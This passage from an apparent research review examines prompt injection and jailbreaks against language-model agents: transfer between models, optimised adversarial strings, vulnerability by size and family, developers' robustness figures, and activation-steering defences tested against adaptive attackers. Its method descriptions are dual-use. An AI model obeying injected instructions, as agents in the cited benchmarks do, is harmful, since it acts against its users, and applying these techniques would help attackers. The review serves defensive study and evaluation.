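A robust model blocks most poor attacks, so an attack that succeeds on it is more likely to be a good one. This alone can make the attack likely to work on other models. Suppose attackers write 1,000 injections, 100 good and 900 poor. On a weak model, the good ones succeed 80% of the time and the poor ones 20%. On a robust model, the rates are 36% and 1%. Suppose also that, among injections of the same quality, success on one model is unrelated to success on the other.

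The robust model falls for 36 good injections and 9 poor ones. Of these 45, the number expected to work on the weak model is

36 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.2 = 30.6, or 68%

The weak model falls for 80 good injections and 180 poor ones. Of these 260, the number expected to work on the robust model is

80 × 0.36 + 180 × 0.01 = 30.6, or 12%

An injection chosen at random would work on the weak model 26% of the time. Selection raises this to 68%, even though the example includes no shared internal representations or interference patterns. A "good" injection could have clear instructions and a plausible pretext, or be placed in a scenario where the harmful action looks normal.

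Selection doesn't make transfer less useful to an attacker, who only needs the injection to work. But it makes the 44–81% from the competition weak evidence about why models share vulnerabilities.

The same problem affects tests of newer attacks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports transfer rates of 79–97% for attacks hidden in the instruction files that agents load to learn new skills. These rates cover only examples that had passed a screening test on the source model, so they do not apply to unscreened attacks.

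However, an attack can work better on another model than on the one used to create it. *NameTrap* (2026) tested whether misleading variable names could make coding agents write insecure code. The names contain no instructions, so this is not prompt injection in the strict sense. Names created using one model caused at least one insecure result on another in 52–73% of model pairs, depending on the agent software, though a single insecure result is a lenient standard for transfer. In 68 of 261 pairs, the names worked better on the second model. An attacker who keeps only the attacks that work well on the source model could therefore miss some that are effective on others.

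### Strings optimised on one model

The competition attacks were mostly readable text. An attacker with white-box access can instead use a program to search for a string of tokens that makes a specific model comply, whether or not the string means anything. Hofer and colleagues did this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They put 15 adjustable tokens before a plain instruction and 15 after it, then repeatedly replaced those tokens to make the model more likely to agree to the instruction.

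Some strings were optimised for a single task and others to work across many tasks. The transfer test used 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal for which the search had found strings that worked on Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Optimised for one task | Optimised for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
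| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The strings kept about 35–76% of their original success rate on other Qwen models and mostly failed on models outside the Qwen family. Some of the success within the family may come from the plain instruction in the middle of each string. On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in a workplace chat setting and 20% in a banking one, but almost never in the other two settings.

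It is also unclear whether the difference in model family prevented transfer. Every model from another family was commercial, and commercial models tend to be better defended than open ones. In the competition, attacks that people wrote against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time, no better than the optimised strings. Dziemian and colleagues also released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Human-written attacks can therefore also fail to transfer from a weak model to a robust one.

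*Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison because it tests both optimised strings and human-written prompts on open models of similar size. It studies direct prompt injection, where the attacker types the text. Strings optimised on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 58.7% of the time on that model, but only 20.7% on Qwen2-7B and about 6% on two Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Prompts collected from human experts succeeded 73.4% of the time on Qwen2.5, 59.2% on Qwen2, and 33.3% and 19.2% on the Llama models. The optimised strings lost much more of their effect between model families, even though the target models were small and open.

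### Why readable text might transfer better

A readable injection works through its meaning, and developers train nearly all chat models to follow instructions in ordinary language, so a clear and plausible instruction could work on any of them. An optimised string may instead depend on how one model's activations respond to particular tokens. Another model has different activations, and its tokenizer may split the string differently. A shared tokenizer and shared training data could explain why the strings kept part of their effect within the Qwen family.

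Li and colleagues used perplexity under GPT-2 to measure how unnatural the texts were. Average perplexity was 99 for the human prompts and more than 17,000 for the optimised strings. Such strings are also easier for a filter to catch.

The success of readable attacks can also depend on the model. When Hofer and colleagues used a language model to search for injections, commands that claimed authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt but largely failed on GPT-5. The injections that worked on GPT-5 presented the harmful action as a normal part of the user's task. In the competition, attacks that imitated a model's reasoning had the highest success rate overall but did slightly worse in the replay than some other types, perhaps because models format their reasoning differently.

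Some optimised attacks transfer between model families. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write attack suffixes. The reward combined the target's behaviour with a second language model's judgement of whether each suffix was better than the best so far. They report that the suffixes also worked on new tasks and other model families. *SEAL* (2026) studied malicious text in the tools that agents use. It optimised this text on open Qwen and Llama models and found that one version remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5, while a second version, which relied on contradictions, transferred less well. The structure of an attack may therefore affect transfer more than whether a program produced it.

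A model trained to write prompt injections can also work on new targets even if its individual injections don't transfer. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacker model against GPT-5.6-Terra, then used it without further training on six other models and had some success on all of them. On a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained to resist prompt injection, the attacker succeeded 49.0% of the time on the first attempt and 87.1% within ten attempts. It needs only black-box access, but it could write a new injection for each case, so this is closer to transfer of a method than transfer of an attack.

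### Searching with activations as a guide

Li and colleagues developed a search for prompt injections that uses an open model's activations but keeps the text readable. They collected activations from successful and failed injections and trained a classifier on them. The search then changes an existing injection one token at a time, using a second language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. It chooses which changes to keep based partly on the classifier's score.

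When Qwen2.5 guided the search, the resulting prompts succeeded 44.1% of the time on the other four models. Strings optimised on Qwen2.5 succeeded 8.4% of the time, and the human prompts 27.9%. But the prompts the search started from already succeeded 41.3% of the time. The table shows success rates before and after the search.

| Model tested | Starting prompts | Search guided by Qwen2.5 | Search guided by Llama 3.1 |
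|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.6% | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4% | 44.0% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.0% | 44.4% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.2% | 23.2% | 21.6% |

With Qwen2.5 as the guide, the success rate rose by 13.6 percentage points on Qwen2.5 itself but by an average of less than 3 on the others. Most of the advantage over the human prompts therefore came from better starting prompts. With Llama 3.1 as the guide, the success rate unexpectedly fell on Llama 3.1 and rose by 15 points on Qwen2.5. This does not fit well with the idea that the search finds changes that work on the guiding model and then transfer to others. Qwen2.5 may be easier to attack with the kinds of changes the search makes.

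The search helped more on two tasks left out of the classifier's training. Average success on the other four models rose from 19.7% to 36.1%, with gains on each model, compared with 31.5% for the human prompts. This is better evidence that activations can help an attacker find text that transfers between models, but two tasks are too few to show how general the benefit is.

### Predicting which suffixes transfer

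In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for internal quantities that predict when an optimised suffix will work on a new request or model. They studied jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. For each of four open models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests.

They measured each activation against the model's refusal direction, r. If a is the activation for a request alone and a′ is the activation with the suffix added, the two main quantities for a suffix are

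- push = a · r − a′ · r
- orthogonal shift = the length of the part of a′ − a that is perpendicular to r

For example, if r = (1, 0), a = (3, 1) and a′ = (1, 2), the suffix's push away from refusal is 2 and its orthogonal shift is 1. Ball and colleagues also measured the original request's alignment with refusal (a · r) and the similarity in meaning between the request used to create the suffix and the new one.

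In all four models, suffixes with a stronger push were more likely to work on new requests to the same model. Push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the alignment of the request mattered more. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, which was positive in some models and negative in others. Similarity in meaning predicted success only weakly. Computing the push requires running the suffix through the model, so these results are more useful for explaining why a suffix worked than for predicting from its text whether it will.

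Suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. In the Llama-to-Qwen direction, an increase in push of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, with the other quantities at their averages. The same increase in the request's alignment with refusal cut the odds by about 70%. In the Qwen-to-Llama direction, none of the quantities significantly predicted success, probably because too few suffixes worked.

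Llama was the harder of these two models to jailbreak, so the direction of transfer matches the competition results. In *SEAL*, Llama models were easier to attack than Qwen models, and attacks transferred better from Qwen to Llama than from Llama to Qwen. How hard the source model is to attack therefore seems to matter more than which company made it, as one would expect if selection plays a large part.

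Ball and colleagues also tested whether changing the predictors would change the results. They rephrased each request ten ways and measured how changes in its alignment with refusal correlated with changes in the suffixes' success rate. The correlation was −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2. Both are statistically significant and have the expected sign, but they account for only about 0.6% and 3% of the variation. Rephrasing also changes other things about a request, so even these small effects may not come from the change in alignment alone.

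A second experiment changed the search to favour suffixes with a stronger push. The success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. This supports the view that the push helps cause success, but the suffixes still nearly always failed.

These predictors may not apply to prompt injection. A request to forward an email might not activate the refusal direction, so a suffix may have little refusal to suppress.

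### Evidence for shared internals

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to separate the effect of an attack's strength from the effect of the models' similarity. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with ten answers to each prompt. To measure similarity, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's activations. They divided the number of neighbour pairs that two models shared by the number that appeared in either model. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity is 50 / 150, or about 0.33.

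Prompts that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another, though this could be a selection effect. But the relationship was more reliable when the two models had similar activations. No pair of models with high similarity had weak transfer, although some pairs with low similarity had strong transfer.

To test whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another from a different family. They trained it on the second model's answers to harmless prompts only, along with its own refusals so that it would not forget how to refuse. The training made the two models' activations more similar, and jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated.

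Differences in attack quality do not readily explain this improvement, because it also appeared on the fixed set of prompts. The improvement is therefore better evidence for shared internals than a high transfer rate alone. But the imitator also learned the other model's style of answering, and the extra training may have changed how easy it was to jailbreak. The experiment covered three pairs of models and did not test prompt injection.

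## Does model size or family predict vulnerability to prompt injection?

Model size poorly predicts vulnerability to prompt injection. Larger models were usually easier to hijack when they ranked documents, but among coding agents the larger model was only sometimes safer. Vulnerability can differ more between families than between sizes, but families also differ in training, which can greatly change vulnerability even in models of the same size.

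### Ranking documents

Some search systems use a language model to reorder the results of a simpler search. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when one of the documents contains an instruction to the model. The first attack tells the model to choose that document, and the second gives it a new definition of relevance that favours the document. An attack succeeds if the model prefers a document that it rejected without the attack text.

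The success rates in the table come from comparisons of two documents, one of which ends with the attack text. The last two columns give nDCG@10 from a separate test of complete rankings. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

| Model | First attack | Second attack | Ranking quality, no attack | Average quality under attack |
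|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.1% | 70.9% | 0.72 | 0.17 |

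Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable. The Gemma results mostly agree, although the second attack worked less well at 27 billion parameters than at 12 billion. In Qwen3, the first attack almost always worked on the smallest model, so its success rate could not rise much with size. The second attack's success rate fell to nearly zero at 1.7 billion parameters but reached 98.2% at 14 billion. When the model chose from four documents instead of two, that rate rose steadily from 36.8% at 0.6 billion to 96.7% at 14 billion. The dip at 1.7 billion therefore depends on how the system asks the model to compare documents.

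The larger models also lost more ranking quality, partly because they started with higher scores. The smallest and largest Qwen3 models both ended at about 0.25, well below the 0.51 of the keyword search that supplied the documents. This severe test put attack text in every irrelevant document among the top 100, which Yin and colleagues accept few real attackers could do.

### Five sizes of Qwen2.5

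*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) mainly traces how injections work inside a model, but it also compares five sizes of Qwen2.5 with Llama 3.1 8B. Its 480 prompts combine 40 hidden instructions with six templates and two kinds of harmless data.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 75.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
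| Qwen2.5 3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 27.1% |

The 4.5-point fall from 7B to 14B could be chance, since the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points even with 480 independent attacks on each model. The 14B model also ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits to fit on one graphics card, which may have changed its behaviour. The 20-point gap between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are almost the same size, is much harder to attribute to chance.

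### Coding agents

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that type commands on an isolated computer. The agents had 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software. The researchers hid instructions from 56 attack scenarios in the files, settings and program output that the agents would read, and an automatic judge decided whether each agent had acted on them. On average, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time.

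| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 29.9% (3B) | 22.0% (8B) |
| Gemma 3 | 18.7% (12B) | 13.8% (27B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 20.9% (14B) | 25.7% (32B) |

The larger model was less vulnerable in two families and more vulnerable in the third. The Llama trend did not clearly continue. On a smaller set of attacks, 25.8% succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B and 29.6% against Llama 3.3 70B, a difference within the margin of error.

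More capable models were not always safer. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, compared with 8.4% on the smaller GPT-5-Nano and 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4. GPT-5 often carried out the hidden instruction as if it were a necessary step in its work, then finished the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

### Two opposed effects of capability

A model can follow a hidden instruction only if it can understand it and carry it out. To ignore the instruction, the model has to recognize that it came from a document and does not serve the user's task. Both abilities tend to improve as models become more capable, so greater capability can help the attacker as well as the user.

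In the following invented example, the success rate is the product of two probabilities.

| Model | Can carry out the instruction | Fails to reject it | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 95% | 29% |
| Medium | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Large | 98% | 30% | 29% |

Attack success rises and then falls with model size because the first ability improves earlier than the second. Testing only the small and medium models would therefore suggest that vulnerability increases with size, while testing only the medium and large ones would suggest that it decreases. Attacks succeed equally often on the small and large models, but a better-written attack might work on the small model, and the small model would become more dangerous if it learned to use more tools.

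This explanation can fit success rates that rise with model size, fall, or do both, so the rates alone are weak evidence for it. Researchers could test it by also measuring how often each model follows the same instruction when the user gives it openly. If the medium model follows the instruction 80% of the time from the user and 56% of the time from the document, it follows the document in 56 / 80 = 70% of the cases in which it can carry out the instruction. Comparing this percentage across sizes would show whether larger models are better at rejecting instructions from documents.

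Whether a model can carry out an instruction also depends on the attack. The first ranking attack requires only the label of one document, which even Qwen3 0.6B can produce. Installing a malicious program may require several correct commands in a row.

### Comparing models that do the task equally well

A low attack success rate is reassuring only if the model can do its legitimate work. Gemma 3 1B, which looks like the most robust of the Gemma rankers, ranked documents worse than keyword search even without an attack. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.2%), because a spending limit cut its runs short. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness.

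Comparing models that perform similarly on the legitimate task removes some of this problem. Several of the agents completed the same share of tasks when not under attack.

| Tasks completed without attack | Model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% |
| 92.5% | GPT-5 | 26.3% |
| 92.5% | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% |
| 72.5% | Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9% |
| 72.5% | Gemma 3 27B | 13.8% |
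| 65.0% | Qwen3 4B | 10.4% |
| 65.0% | GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% |

Among the three best agents, the attack success rate varied more than threefold, so ability at the task cannot explain the difference. These agents are only roughly matched in ability, because each completion rate is based on 40 tasks. The automatic judge also missed 24 of 60 hijacked runs that people had identified in a sample weighted towards difficult cases. A separate check for concrete traces of hijacking, such as changed credentials, put the three agents in the same order but closer together, at 36.2%, 25.8% and 19.6%.

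In the ranking study, Llama 3.1 8B and Flan-T5-XL, an older 3-billion-parameter Google model, both scored 0.695 without an attack. Under attack, Llama's average fell to 0.285, while Flan-T5-XL's was 0.700. Yin and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5's encoder protects it. The encoder is a separate part that reads the whole input in both directions before the model starts to write. But Flan-T5 was also trained differently and could not produce a ranked list when the prompt asked for one, so it may resist hidden instructions because it follows fewer kinds of instruction in general. Among newer models, architecture made little difference. The average attack success rate was 84.8% on a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 and 83.6% on a dense version of similar total size.

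### Training and chat format

The clearest evidence that training affects vulnerability comes from Meta-SecAlign, a pair of Llama models with extra training to resist prompt injection. Nguyen and colleagues compared each with the ordinary Llama model of the same size. The extra training cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% at 8 billion parameters, and from 29.6% to 7.8% at 70 billion. Both reductions are much larger than the 4-point difference between the two ordinary models, even though the larger model has almost nine times as many parameters.

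Yu and colleagues suggest that training and chat format (the markers and layout that separate the user's words from other text) could explain the gap between Qwen2.5 and Llama. Their results give little support to the chat format explanation. On 96 agent tasks, they report the same success rate for Qwen2.5 7B, 84.4%, in three different formats. This covers only one model, and another might depend more on its usual markers.

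Formatting can help when it comes with an explicit warning. In INFUSE, labelling everything the agent read as files or program output, and reminding it not to follow instructions there, lowered the average attack success rate by 32.5 points. Telling the agent at every step to follow only the user's original instruction lowered it from 58.2% to 14.3%. These tests used five models and tasks chosen because attacks on them often succeeded, so the reductions would be smaller across the whole benchmark.

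### The software around the model

The same model can behave differently in another agent program, which may offer it different tools and describe its job differently. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple program used for the main tests, and replayed them in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 replays (22.4%) succeeded.

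| Model | Program | Replays | Succeeded again | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 25 | 28.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Code | 122 | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Code | 98 | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Codex CLI | 118 | 21.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | Codex CLI | 43 | 9.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 50 | 16.0% | 56.0% |

The replay does not show that the commercial programs are safer overall. It left out attacks that had failed in Mini-SWE-Agent, some of which might have worked in the other programs. Some of the attacks that succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent might also have failed there on a second attempt. GPT-4o-mini completed few of the users' tasks in either commercial program, so it may often have stopped before it reached the hidden instruction.

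Even so, a success rate measured in one program is a poor predictor of the rate in another. The models' ranking by vulnerability may also change. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, but those that did were more likely to work again when replayed in another program than successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini were. Haiku had only 25 replays, so this difference could be due to chance.

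### Task length and reasoning

Task length itself is unlikely to make models more vulnerable, although a longer task might give an attacker more chances because the agent reads more text and takes more actions. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.50 across about 15 models. But when Nguyen and colleagues compared runs by the same model, the correlation was approximately zero. Models that take many steps may share some other weakness, or the pattern across models may be chance, since the sample is small.

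The kind of task mattered more. Averaged across models, attack success ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical writing task. General knowledge was a weak predictor, with a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

The best way to test how reasoning affects vulnerability is to switch it on and off in the same model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports this comparison for Claude Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts when the model reasoned before acting and in none when it did not. The difference is too small to show that reasoning generally makes models more vulnerable.

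### Developers' figures for 2026

The most recent models resist most of the attacks that their developers try. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August figures, in which indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, so the type of attack mattered far more than the choice among these models. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

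A persistent attacker can have good odds even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts.

Attack success rates vary widely within Anthropic's model family. VentureBeat reports that attacks in browser tests without safeguards succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. In a separate test by Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, described in the notes in *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview, about 14% against Sonnet 4.6 and about 18% against Opus 4.6.

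A model's rank also depends on the test. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark but ranked between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September models, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved.

Developers credit training and safeguards around the model for resistance to attacks. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses in its models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits new training techniques for making Astra more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't show that they also reduced vulnerability to prompt injection. When Anthropic's browser agent ran on Opus 4.8, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, a larger reduction than the difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos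 Preview without safeguards.

These figures cannot be used to rank the companies, because each company chooses its own attacks and settings. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Tests by outsiders can also find weaknesses that other tests miss. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider during long business tasks. The models include Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has successfully attacked.

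## Can steering stop prompt injection, and does that defence work across models?

Steering can block most prompt injections in several open models, including many that an attacker has adapted to the defence. But developers have to refit it for each model, and it is much less reliable when an injection changes only a detail of the user's request, such as the address an email goes to.

### From reading an injection to obeying it

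As with other concepts, a probe may detect an injection from a signal that has little effect on the model's output. Yu and colleagues therefore compared what probes could detect with what edits could change in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B.

They first trained probes to tell whether a command was an instruction or only data. For example, a request to do a calculation is an instruction when the user makes it directly, but data when it appears in a note the user wants summarised. In the strictest test, they reversed the link between quotation marks and the command's role after training, so a probe that relied on quotation marks would fail. The probe scored 0.924, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508. In an easier test, a probe already had a perfect score at layer 4.

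Yu and colleagues then used causal tracing, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on one request that needed a weather tool and another that needed a calculator. They then repeated the calculator run, but at one layer they replaced the activation just before the answer with the one from the weather run. If the model chose the weather tool, the activation at that layer was enough to determine the choice. The model never chose the weather tool when they replaced the activation at layer 16 or earlier, and always did when they replaced it at layer 18 or later.

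Next, they replaced only the part of the activation along the direction that separates instructions from data. This never changed the choice of tool at layer 16, but changed it in 82% of cases at layer 18 and 98% at layer 22. Replacing the rest of the activation changed it in at most 7% of cases. The distinction between instructions and data can therefore be read many layers before an edit along that direction changes the output. However, both requests were genuine instructions and so had the same role, which suggests that by layer 18 the direction also carries information about which tool to use.

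The injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle emails, bank payments and similar tasks while reading data that an attacker may have altered. On 240 workplace-chat tasks, the direction from the probe experiment lowered the attack success rate only from 34.6% to 33.8%. A direction computed from runs in which the model obeyed or resisted an injection lowered the rate to 21.2%.

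The position of the edit mattered too. On another 96 tasks, editing the activation just before the agent acted cut attack success from 84.4% to 31.3%, and editing the injected text cut it to 28.1%. Editing a random token had almost no effect. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

A defence should therefore intervene in layers where an edit changes behaviour, which may be much later than the first layer where a probe works. It should probably also cover the whole tool output. In tasks with three or more steps, editing one token at layer 20 left attack success at 38.6%, but editing one at layer 24 left it at 84.1%. Across all 96 tasks, editing the full output at layer 24 lowered the rate from 54.2% to 32.3%. A defender also wouldn't know which tokens contain the injection.

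### Does mistaking the speaker cause injections to work?

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) proposes that models identify who is speaking partly from how a text sounds, so they follow hidden commands that sound like the user. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* cites that paper's finding that attack success rose from 2% for the commands a probe rated least user-like to 70% for those it rated most user-like.

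That correlation does not show that the signal the probe reads causes the model to obey. Mogford found the same trends as the main results in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, but could not establish the cause. Steering along a probe's direction had no clear effect, but neither did steering along a direction built to control compliance, so the test may have been too weak. Replacing the activations of the injected text cut attack success from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size worked just as well. These tests used only 16 harmful requests.

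A member of the original team replied that the probe's direction measures the model's perception of roles and is not necessarily the direction that controls that perception. A later forum experiment on the same model supports this. It used a direction computed from identical commands labelled as coming from the user or from a tool, and steering towards "user" raised attack success from nearly 0% to nearly 80%.

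### How CounterSteer works

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, turns the search for a controlling direction into a defence. The procedure has five steps, repeated for each model:

1. Build pairs of episodes that differ only in whether the model follows an instruction hidden in a tool's output. The instructions vary in wording, requested action and how much authority they claim.
2. At each layer, subtract the average activation when the model resists from the average when it obeys.
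3. Check that separate parts of the data give similar directions, and that the direction still separates the two outcomes for a level of claimed authority left out of the fit.
4. Steer in both directions on new attacks. Subtracting the vector must make the model obey less often and adding it must make it obey more often, without stopping it from acting at all.
5. Recompute the vector from the full set of examples, choose the layers and strength, and subtract it from every token of every tool's output as the model reads it.

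The edit is

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

where d is the direction, with length 1, and σ is the usual variation of activations along it. The fraction restores the original length. For example, if h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and ασ = 2, the subtraction gives (1, 4), and rescaling to length 5 gives about (1.2, 4.9).

The edit applies to harmless tool output as well, so an attacker has no detector to fool. It leaves the user's request and the model's own text unchanged.

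A direction that separated attacks cleanly failed Step 4 because steering along it left attack success at 29.9%, compared with 30.3% without steering. The useful direction also differed between models. Steering along a user-versus-tool direction changed attack success in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B. Gemma 4 31B passed only half of the check because attacks already succeeded every time, so adding the vector could not raise the rate.

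CounterSteer is an example of method transfer, because each model needs its own vector, layers and strength. The full procedure took one day for Llama 3.1 8B. For gpt-oss-20b, the development search covered at least 16 directions and 20 variants, and Russinovich chose to mix in the role direction, so the result for that model partly reflects a skilled developer's choices.

### Results on five models

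The table shows results from single-step tests on held-out examples and from 180 AgentDojo cases. Ranges in the table cover several kinds of attack. The last column gives the number of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed with the defence on, as a share of the number completed without it.

| Model | Single-step attacks, undefended | Defended | AgentDojo attacks, undefended | Defended | Useful work kept |
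|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 59–98% | 0–13.5% | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B (Alibaba) | 52–100% | 0–17.3% | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 87–96% | 0–3.8% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 106B (Z.ai) | 81% | 1.9% | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 21% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The procedure transferred to models from different companies, but the table leaves out some failures. For Llama, Russinovich found no usable steering strength against web-page injections that changed the details of a legitimate action. Without a defence, these injections succeeded every time. Llama also completed only about a quarter of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks, so steering could not have reduced its performance by much.

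On gpt-oss-20b, CounterSteer cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39% to zero, excluding cases where the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document. Some attacks still succeeded in those cases, but CounterSteer isn't designed to stop them, because the user has given the document authority.

The vectors came from data separate from AgentDojo, which makes these results more impressive. Yu and colleagues found that a direction fitted to workplace-chat tasks barely reduced attack success on another part of the benchmark, from 31.2% to 30.5%. The difference may come from CounterSteer's more varied examples, or from its use of three layers and the whole tool output.

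### Side effects and random directions

The 94.4% figure for gpt-oss-20b comes from scoring that ignores unusual spaces and dashes, which cause the benchmark's original checker to reject some correct answers. With that checker, the figure was 85.2%. GLM-4.5-Air kept all its useful work on AgentDojo but only 78.8% on a harder benchmark.

Steering also made gpt-oss-20b worse at reasoning about text in a tool's output. Its score on maths problems did not change, but multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.8 percentage points, and the share of formatting and similar instructions it followed fell by 15.2 points.

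Two random directions of the same strength reduced useful work even more than the fitted vector did, so much of that loss probably comes from the size of the edit. Random directions could also stop attacks. In one comparison, attack success was 2.6% with the fitted vector and 19.1% with a matched random one. On other data, attack success with random directions ranged from 0% to 47.7%. Russinovich tested too few random directions for the fitted vector's advantage to reach conventional statistical significance.

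### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because the attacks were written without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attacker, with black-box or white-box access, studies the defence and changes the attack until it works.

AutoDojo, an automated attacker, rewrites an injection over six rounds using feedback from the defended agent. An attack counts as successful if any version works. CounterSteer lowered AutoDojo's success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% in gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% in Qwen3-30B. In gpt-oss-20b, the injections had a 14.7% success rate before any rewriting, so rewriting added little.

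In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell only from 37.7% to 30.7%. Yu and colleagues' edit also failed to reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks on this model, which was 26.3% without the edit and 27.4% with it. They did not test adaptive attacks on Gemma or GLM, so the evidence that CounterSteer withstands such attacks comes mainly from two of the five models.

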